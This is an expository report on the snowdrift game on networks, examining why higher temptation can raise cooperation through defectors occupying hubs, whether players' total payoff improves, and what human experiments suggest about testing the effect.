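If both players have an α of 0.3, total cooperation rises with the temptation T, and this doesn't depend entirely on random choice. When T is below 4.33, both players defect. Above 4.33, there are also two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects. If the players reach either one, cooperation rises from none to half.

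The formula is the same as Hauert's for the mixture of cooperators and defectors in a well-mixed population, once the payoffs include what each player gains from its partner's success. A large population of such players would therefore show the same rise in cooperation as two players do, without any network.

The effect is more limited when P − S is larger than T − R. Altruism can then turn the game into a coordination game. The formula still gives an equilibrium in which players choose at random, but players who adjust their behaviour step by step would move away from it.

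The effect of temptation also depends on what a player expects its partner to do. Hashidate finds that when altruism is private and a player thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, a higher temptation means the player must be more altruistic to cooperate. In the example above, his formula implies that a higher temptation encourages cooperation only if the player thinks its partner has less than a one-in-four chance of cooperating. This is because a player has more reason to care about the payoff a defector would receive when it expects its partner to defect.

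### Does total cooperation rise?

The table compares these mechanisms with hub occupation, the takeover of hubs by defectors on scale-free networks.

| mechanism | who gains when the incentive to defect grows | total cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| hub occupation | cooperators with few neighbours | rises over some ranges of r |
| cycle with loners | loners | changes little; rises slightly on random networks |
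| cycle with punishing cooperators | punishing cooperators | can rise |
| two neutral populations | cooperators in the other population | falls slightly |
| three neutral populations | eventually, cooperators in the population with the highest temptation | can rise to 100% |
| two interacting lattices | cooperators on the lattice that mostly defects | stays near one half, with less risk of collapse |
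| mild altruism | cooperators with mildly altruistic partners | can rise |

One defecting hub can lead many players to cooperate, but a cycle on a lattice does not multiply the effect of a single defector in this way. When the temptation rises in one of two neutral populations, that population's cooperators lose slightly more places than the other population's cooperators gain. In Szolnoki and Chen's pair and group games, cooperation also depended on which kind of cooperator displaced the other.

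A simulation could distinguish hub occupation from a cycle by following individual players. In the memory game, players can settle into fixed actions, with defectors on the hubs, whereas players in a cycle keep changing strategy even when the share of each strategy is steady. A cycle also produces the pattern when everyone has the same number of neighbours.

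## Are players better off when cooperation peaks?

Players are probably not better off when cooperation peaks. The total payoff in the one-parameter snowdrift game depends on how many links join two defectors, not on how many players cooperate. On a BA network with an average degree of four, the total at the cooperation peak is at most about 3% higher than at r = 0.1, and more likely slightly lower. The peak does shift payoff from players with few neighbours to the hubs.

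### Counting links instead of cooperators

Two linked cooperators earn 1 each, or 2 together. A cooperator and a defector earn 1 − r and 1 + r, which also makes 2. Two linked defectors earn nothing. On any network, therefore,

total payoff = 2 × (number of links − number of links between two defectors)

This is a special case of a formula Bramoullé derived for any symmetric two-player game on a network. The formula adds up the joint payoff of each type of link.

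The two drivers together gain 2b − c whether one or both of them cooperate by shovelling, because a second shoveller does half of the work but creates no further benefit.

In a well-mixed population, the cooperation level still indicates how well players do. Two defectors meet with probability (1 − f_C)², so the average payoff per encounter is 1 − (1 − f_C)², which rises with f_C. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* likewise reports that promoting cooperators in the snowdrift game amounts to raising the average payoff when groups are well mixed. On a network, the number of cooperators does not determine how many links join two defectors.

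### Who earns what on a star

On a star, either the hub cooperates and the leaves defect, or the reverse. With ten leaves and r = 0.4, the payoffs are as follows.

| | cooperators | hub earns | each leaf earns | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hub cooperates | 1 | 6 | 1.4 | 20 |
| hub defects | 10 | 14 | 0.6 | 20 |

The second arrangement has ten times as many cooperators as the first but the same total payoff. Ten of the eleven players are worse off, because each leaf earns less than half as much as before. The hub earns about four times as much as a leaf in the first arrangement and 23 times as much in the second.

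When players start at random and take turns, average cooperation on the star rises with r, but the total payoff stays at 20 for every r.

The leaves still earn more than the zero they would get if everyone defected. Other kinds of cooperation on unequal networks can leave some players worse off than if everyone defected. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) examined a network of 379 scientists linked by joint papers. In one version of its model, each producer pays a fixed cost and divides a fixed benefit among its neighbours. At the benefit-to-cost ratio where evolution begins to favour producers, 75 of the 379 would be worse off if everyone produced than if nobody did.

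### The total at low r and at the peak

When r is below 1/k, where k is the largest degree in the network, no two defectors are linked in any equilibrium, because one defecting neighbour is enough to make any player cooperate. Every link then yields a combined payoff of 2, so best reply already gives the highest possible total. A higher r can only leave the total unchanged or reduce it.

Bramoullé's network of four linked hubs with two leaves each has 14 links, so the total payoff cannot exceed 28. In the equilibria that players reach in the long run if mistakes are very rare, total payoff falls when cooperation rises and rises when cooperation falls.

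| r | cooperators | links between defectors | total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | 5 of 12 | 0 | 28 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 6 of 12 | 1 | 26 |
| above 2/3 | 7 of 12 | 3 | 22 |

The losses come from the hubs, which are linked to each other and defect more as r rises. Bramoullé's result about links implies that, in these long-run equilibria, the total payoff never rises with r on any network.

On a BA network with a hub of 200 neighbours, r would have to be below 0.005 to rule out links between defectors, but such links are rare at much higher values too. In equilibrium, at most a share r of a defector's neighbours defect. At r = 0.1, a defector with fewer than ten neighbours therefore has no defecting neighbours, and a defector with ten or more has at most one in ten. If the average degree is four, players with ten or more neighbours account for about 27% of all link ends. At most 2.7%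 of links can then join two defectors, so the players already earn at least 97% of the maximum. More cooperation can therefore add very little. With an average degree of eight and r = 0.05, the same calculation gives at least 98.8%.

These limits are calculated from the best-reply rule, not taken from published results, and they assume players have settled. Wang and colleagues did not report how many defectors were linked at the peak, but they found defectors on almost all the high-degree nodes. Suppose every player with ten or more neighbours defects and everyone else cooperates. If these defectors link to each other about as often as they would by chance, 27% of 27%, or about 7%, of links join two defectors. The total would then be about 93% of the maximum, slightly less than at r = 0.1.

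Total payoff also seems to fall less sharply than cooperation just after the peak. In the rough calculation for an average degree of four, cooperation falls from 61% to 39% as r passes 0.5. At r = 0.49, cooperators hold 53% of the link ends and defectors hold 47%, so links between cooperators exceed links between defectors by 6% of all links. By the symmetry between r and 1 − r, there are as many links between defectors at r = 0.51 as between cooperators at r = 0.49. Links between defectors therefore increase by 6% of all links, and the total payoff falls by 6% of its maximum. Most of the players who switch have few neighbours, so they affect f_C much more than the total payoff.

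### What a higher r stands for

These comparisons use rescaled payoffs, in which a cleared road is always worth 2 to the pair, net of labour. This requires b = 1 + r and c = 2r. Moving r from 0.1 to 0.49 therefore raises the labour from 0.2 to 0.98 and the value of getting home from 1.1 to 1.49, and it is hard to think of a policy that would do both.

A more natural reason for r to rise is that the same trip home requires more shovelling. If b stays at 1 as r rises from 0.1 to 0.49, the labour c rises from 0.18 to 0.66, and the pair's gain from each cleared road, 2b − c, falls by 26%, from 1.82 to 1.34. A gain of at most 3% from having fewer linked defectors could not make up for that loss.

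With the rescaled payoffs, r is the amount transferred from the cooperator to the defector on each link between the two. Szabó and Szolnoki (2011), in *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, modelled players on a square lattice who could weigh their neighbours' payoffs as well as their own. Players who weighted both equally behaved as if they split the income from each link, and with little noise they reached the highest possible total payoff. In the one-parameter snowdrift game, splitting the income would give each player 1 on every link with at least one cooperator, so r would no longer affect their decisions.

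In the one-parameter game, the temptation T and the lone cooperator's payoff S add up to 2. If T rises and S stays the same, a link between a cooperator and a defector yields a total of more than 2. Szabó and Szolnoki show that on a square lattice, full cooperation gives the highest total payoff when T + S is below 2, but a chessboard of cooperators and defectors does when T + S is above 2.

Whether players as a whole gain from a higher T depends on where the extra money comes from. Suppose a government raises T from 1.4 to 1.8 on the ten-leaf star by paying defectors 0.4 for each cooperating neighbour. The players' total payoff rises from 20 to 24 in both equilibria, but the subsidy costs 4. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) defines social welfare as the players' total payoff minus what an outside institution spends.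 By that measure, the subsidy doesn't raise welfare unless it improves behaviour. On other networks it could make behaviour worse, because best repliers would respond to it as they do to a higher r, and more defectors might end up linked to each other.

The extra payoff could also be real. In one of Bramoullé's examples, two trading countries each specialize in either raw materials or manufactured goods. They earn 3 and 5 if they choose differently, but only 1 or 2 each if they choose the same. Because differences between neighbours are valuable in themselves here, a planner would want to maximize the number of links between countries with different specializations, rather than the number of countries with either one.

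### Why researchers count cooperators

The cooperation level is a better guide to players' payoffs in the games that first made it a popular measure. In the donation game, each additional cooperator adds the same net amount to the total payoff for each of its links, so on a lattice, where all players have the same number of links, the total payoff is exactly proportional to f_C. In the linear public-goods game, each contributed unit adds F − 1 to the total payoff.

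Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the most cooperative outcome may not be the best if cooperation is expensive to promote. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, modelled a well-mixed population of fifty players who learned by imitation, with an institution that punished defectors. When each unit of spending took three units from defectors, the total payoff minus the institution's spending was highest at about 80% cooperation. Harsher punishment raised cooperation further but lowered this net total. When the institution instead rewarded cooperators, and each unit spent delivered only 0.7 units, the net total was highest at about 50% cooperation. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) says that models of outside interventions still largely overlook social welfare.

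In Han and colleagues' work, the gap between cooperation and welfare comes from the cost of the incentives. In the snowdrift game on a network, the two can diverge even without such incentives.

In the best-shot game, equilibria with more cooperation leave players worse off overall. Every player has access to the good in every equilibrium, so Dall'Asta and colleagues treat the equilibrium with the fewest contributors as the best. In one of their examples, a firm with scarce parking wants its employees to share cars. The "cooperators" are the employees who drive, so the firm wants as few of them as possible.

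### Encouraging selfishness as a policy

Wang and colleagues suggested encouraging selfish behaviour. Doing so can raise the number of cooperators in their simulations, but it is poor advice for anyone who wants the players to be better off.

At r = 0.1, where hubs mostly cooperate, a player whose two neighbours are both hubs can defect and earn 2.2. At r = 0.49, where hubs mostly defect, the same player cooperates and earns 1.02. If all the neighbours of a fifty-link hub switch from defecting to cooperating in this way, the hub's payoff rises from 45 to 74.5. Half of the players on this network have only two neighbours, so the policy would probably lower the typical player's payoff.

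More cooperators may still be desirable because their work may benefit people who aren't playing, whom the payoffs leave out. But this favours the peak only if the benefit depends on how many players cooperate, not on how much work they do. On the ten-leaf star, a cooperating hub clears ten roads by itself, and ten cooperating leaves clear one each, so other people who use those roads benefit equally either way.

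In another of Bramoullé's examples, cities choose between clean and polluting technology. The number of cooperators could matter more here. Suppose each clean city also spares people outside the network an amount g of damage. With the star's payoffs, society as a whole gets 20 + g if only the hub is clean and 20 + 10g if all the leaves are. The second arrangement is clearly better for society, though the leaves bear the burden. If the hub is also a much larger city, switching it to clean technology might spare outsiders more than g, which would narrow the gap.

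Having many cooperators also spreads risk. If the hub is the star's only cooperator and it fails to shovel for one round, the total drops from 20 to 0. If the ten leaves are cooperating instead and one of them fails, the total drops only to 18. But any of the ten leaves could fail, so if all players are equally likely to fail, the average loss is the same in both cases. Having many cooperators only makes the loss vary less from round to round.

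A planner who cares about total payoff and cannot change r would do better to pay some hubs to cooperate. Suppose that at r = 0.49 a defecting hub has fifty neighbours, twenty of whom also defect. If the hub starts cooperating, it loses 4.5 but its neighbours gain 44.5 between them, so the total rises by 40. A payment of just over 4.5 would persuade it to switch. Some of its cooperating neighbours would then defect, as they do in the best-shot game, and cooperation might fall. Total payoff would also fall only if these new defectors created more links between defectors than the twenty that the hub's switch removed.

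## What do experiments with people show?

No experiment seems to have varied the temptation to defect in a snowdrift game on a network with hubs, so the effect is untested on people. Experiments with related games support parts of the explanation. When one person's contribution can replace another's, well-connected subjects tend to leave the contributing to poorly connected ones. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, however, people cooperate more when their neighbours do. If they behaved the same way in a snowdrift game, defecting hubs would reduce cooperation.

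### Do well-connected people contribute less?

Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental Games on Networks*, had students play the best-shot game on five-player networks. A subject earned 100 points if she or at least one neighbour contributed, and contributing cost her 50 points. In the simplest network, players A, B, C, D and E formed a line. A second network added a link between B and D, and a third added that link and removed the one between C and D.

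Forty of the students knew the whole network and their own position in it. Each network has some equilibria with two contributors and others with three. On all three networks, the subjects favoured the equilibrium in which A, C and E contribute and B and D do not, and 87.6% of individual choices matched it. Whole groups played it 37% of the time in the first twenty rounds and 68% in the last twenty. A and E, who had one neighbour each, almost always contributed. B and D, who had two or three neighbours, contributed at most about 10% of the time.

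The group earns 350 points in total with three contributors, but it would earn 400 with two. Charness and colleagues suggest that subjects preferred the safer arrangement. If B contributes on behalf of A and C and then stops, all three can lose 50 points, whereas if A stops contributing in the equilibrium the subjects chose, only A loses.

How often people contributed did not depend only on how many neighbours they had. On the line, B, C and D each have two neighbours, but C went from contributing in 53% of rounds in the first half to 81% in the second. Both of C's neighbours were free-riding, so C had to contribute or get nothing.

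Another eighty students knew only how many neighbours they had and how likely each network was. The network with five links had a 20% chance of being the real one for half of them and an 80% chance for the other half. The two networks with four links were equally likely.

| neighbours | contributed, 20% chance of five links | contributed, 80% chance of five links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 93% |
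| 2 | 28% | 60% |
| 3 | 1% | 10% |

The middle row is the closest thing to a human test of what Wang and colleagues called passive decision making. On the five-link network, only C has two neighbours, and both of them have three. So when the chance of that network rises from 20% to 80%, the probability that a two-neighbour player's neighbours both have three rises from 11% to 67%. Subjects with two neighbours contributed about twice as often when they could expect well-connected neighbours, who rarely contributed.

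The experiment can't show whether a greater temptation to defect turns hubs into defectors, because the cost of contributing never changed and doesn't affect best replies in the best-shot game anyway. The best-connected subjects also had only three neighbours.

Rosenkranz and Weitzel's *Network Structure and Strategic Investments* (2011) tested 300 subjects in groups of four on six networks, including a star. Subjects could contribute any amount from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and did best when their own and their neighbours' contributions added up to 1. On the star, the centre contributed 0.34 on average and the leaves 0.56 each. The centre earned 65.5 points per round and each leaf 24.0. In about 5% of rounds, groups exactly reached the equilibrium in which only the leaves contribute. They never reached the one in which only the centre does.

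These subjects coordinated much less well than those of Charness and colleagues, perhaps partly because they had 101 options instead of two. A snowdrift player also has only two options, so the best-shot experiment is the better guide. But neither experiment had a hub with anything like fifty neighbours. Charness and colleagues mention a 2006 experiment in which groups found it harder to reach a shared goal on networks grown the same way as BA networks than on small-world networks, but everyone in that experiment received the same payoff, so nobody was tempted to free-ride.

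### Do people respond to the payoffs?

The snowdrift experiments in *If cooperation is likely punish mildly* varied r directly, and cooperators did not persist when r was high. The subjects were 320 students at Wenzhou University, who played in groups of five, each against the other four.

If players with four neighbours each always chose the exact best reply, groups would settle at four cooperators when r is below 1/4, then three, then two as r rises, and one when r is above 3/4. Best reply therefore correctly predicts that cooperation falls as r rises, but it predicts too much cooperation at high r. At r = 0.9, the last cooperator in a group would earn only 0.4 in total, while each defector would earn 1.9. Subjects may have refused to cooperate for so little while others earned so much more. On a BA network, small-degree players would face a similar choice when their hubs defect, though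 at r = 0.49 they would still earn 0.51 from each defector by cooperating.

In *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007) compared the snowdrift game with the prisoner's dilemma. They put 96 students in pairs, and each pair played one game for twelve rounds. In the snowdrift game, getting home was worth 300 and shovelling cost 200, so r was 0.5. Subjects cooperated 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected in a well-mixed population. In the prisoner's dilemma they cooperated 29% of the time, although a selfish player would never cooperate in a single-round game.

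The 48% is consistent with the line f_C = 1 − r, but it tests the line at only one value of r. Cooperation is also 50% in a pair where one player always shovels and the other never does, and two players who each choose the best reply to the other could settle into those roles at any r between 0 and 1. Repeating the experiment at r = 0.2 would distinguish the two explanations, because cooperation should be 80% if the line holds and 50% if players settle into fixed roles.

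Whether people take on fixed roles seems to depend on whom they play against. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) let subjects change their actions continuously during a two-minute hawk-dove game. When everyone belonged to one population, play came close to the mixed equilibrium. When members of one population met only members of another, play moved towards an unequal equilibrium in which one side cooperates and the other defects. People on a star might also separate into roles, since the leaves meet only the hub. But these subjects all faced the same payoffs, and the experiment does not show how roles would change with r.

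### Do people copy, reciprocate or choose a best reply?

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, described in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012). They placed 625 people on a square lattice with four neighbours each, and another 604 on an unequal network where people had between two and sixteen neighbours. As in the models, each subject chose one action per round against all neighbours. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), a reanalysis of the data, reports that cooperation on both networks was about 60% at the start and about 35% later.

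The unequal network helps cooperators in simulations where players copy successful neighbours, but it did not help them when people played. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) reports that the subjects could see their neighbours' payoffs but did not copy those who earned more, which may explain the difference. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that people responded to what their neighbours did, and were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round.

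Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation because a person's response to their neighbours depends on their own last action. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) shows that the network does not affect the cooperation level in a population of such people and some steady cooperators and defectors.

Best reply does not describe these subjects either. In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting never earns a player less than cooperating, so best repliers had no selfish reason to keep cooperating, yet about a third of choices were still cooperative. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether people would choose best replies in a snowdrift game, where a player whose neighbour defects has a selfish reason to cooperate.

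The response to neighbours was also weak. Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, used responses measured in earlier experiments to calculate how much people would cooperate on any network. Without influence from neighbours, 28.4% of choices would be cooperative. If people respond to the share of neighbours who cooperate, their neighbours' influence adds about seven percentage points, whatever the network. If they respond to the number of cooperating neighbours instead, each additional neighbour per person adds about 0.6 points.

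If snowdrift players responded as weakly, who occupied the hubs would hardly matter, and a peak would be hard to detect. If they also responded in the same direction, a defecting hub would make its neighbours slightly less cooperative, and the second half of Wang and colleagues' explanation would fail.

Experiments differ on whether network structure affects cooperation. *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* reports high and stable cooperation on fixed networks when the benefit of cooperating is large compared with the number of neighbours. This is the ordinary relationship, in which people cooperate more when defecting is less attractive. Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, found no significant effect of network structure in a public-goods game with 24 players. Their networks ranged from separate cliques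 to a random network in which everyone had the same number of neighbours, so they did not test hubs.

There is some evidence that people copy high earners. In *Social Learning Strategies and Cooperative Behaviour*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2021) had 286 people play online in groups of four. Each person could contribute up to ten units to a pot that was doubled and shared. In the snowdrift version, nobody earned anything unless the pot reached ten units. Average contributions were around six units and changed little between rounds. Among people who could see what others did, contributions were more consistent with copying the highest earner than with copying the majority or a high-status member, but the effect was small compared with people's general willingness to contribute.

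The best-shot results support best reply more clearly. Subjects with two neighbours contributed more when they could expect those neighbours to free-ride, which is the opposite of reciprocity. A likely reason is that a best-shot player whose neighbours free-ride gets nothing unless she contributes, whereas cooperating with a defector in the prisoner's dilemma brings no reward. In the snowdrift game, cooperating with a defector does bring a reward, but it shrinks as r rises.

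In Kümmerli and colleagues' snowdrift game, 12 of the 48 players usually cooperated after a round in which they had defected and their partner had cooperated. This fits tit-for-tat and is the opposite of a best reply to the partner's last move. Another 17 usually kept defecting after such a round. Kümmerli and colleagues classed them as following win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats a move that paid well and otherwise changes it. But a best replier would also keep defecting in this situation, so these players could have been following either rule. The other 19 had no clear strategy. People in the same game therefore seem to follow different rules, and a model in which everyone uses exact best reply is too simple.

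### How could an experiment test the effect?

The simplest first experiment would use a star network with one hub and nine leaves. A computer would give each of the ten players a random starting action, and the players would then take turns, in random order, to change their actions until nobody wanted to. If they chose exact best replies, the hub would end up defecting about 10% of the time at r = 0.1 and 50% of the time at r = 0.45, and average cooperation would rise from 18% to 50%. By a standard sample-size calculation, about twenty stars at each value of r, or 400 people in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in how often hubs defect.

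The experimenter could also raise r for the hub alone. If the hub then defects more often and its leaves respond by cooperating, both parts of the explanation hold for people. If the leaves respond by defecting, they are reciprocating or copying. Hiding other players' payoffs in some groups would help distinguish reciprocating from copying, since people can't copy the highest earner if they don't know who it is.

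Finding the peak would require a larger network with many two-neighbour players and a few hubs, such as a BA network with an average degree of four. The control would be a second network in which everyone has four neighbours. Useful values of r would be 0.1, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55, which avoid the fractions at which players with the most common numbers of neighbours are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Testing 0.49 against 0.51 would be pointless with people, because many two-neighbour players would earn almost the same from either choice.

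The rise in cooperation between r = 0.35 and r = 0.45 may be too small to detect. In the rough calculation for exact best reply, cooperation rose by only four percentage points from r = 0.35 to r = 0.49, and human mistakes would probably shrink that increase. If cooperation varied between groups with a standard deviation of ten points, detecting a four-point difference would take almost a hundred networks at each value of r. With fifty people per network, comparing two values would take nearly 10,000 subjects.

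Comparing r = 0.1 with r = 0.45 would be more practical. Cooperation in a well-mixed population would fall from 90% to 55%, so even finding no change on the BA network would be striking. The experimenter should also record each player's actions and degree. If cooperation did not fall but hubs were no more likely to defect at r = 0.45 than at r = 0.1, defectors taking over the hubs could not explain the result.
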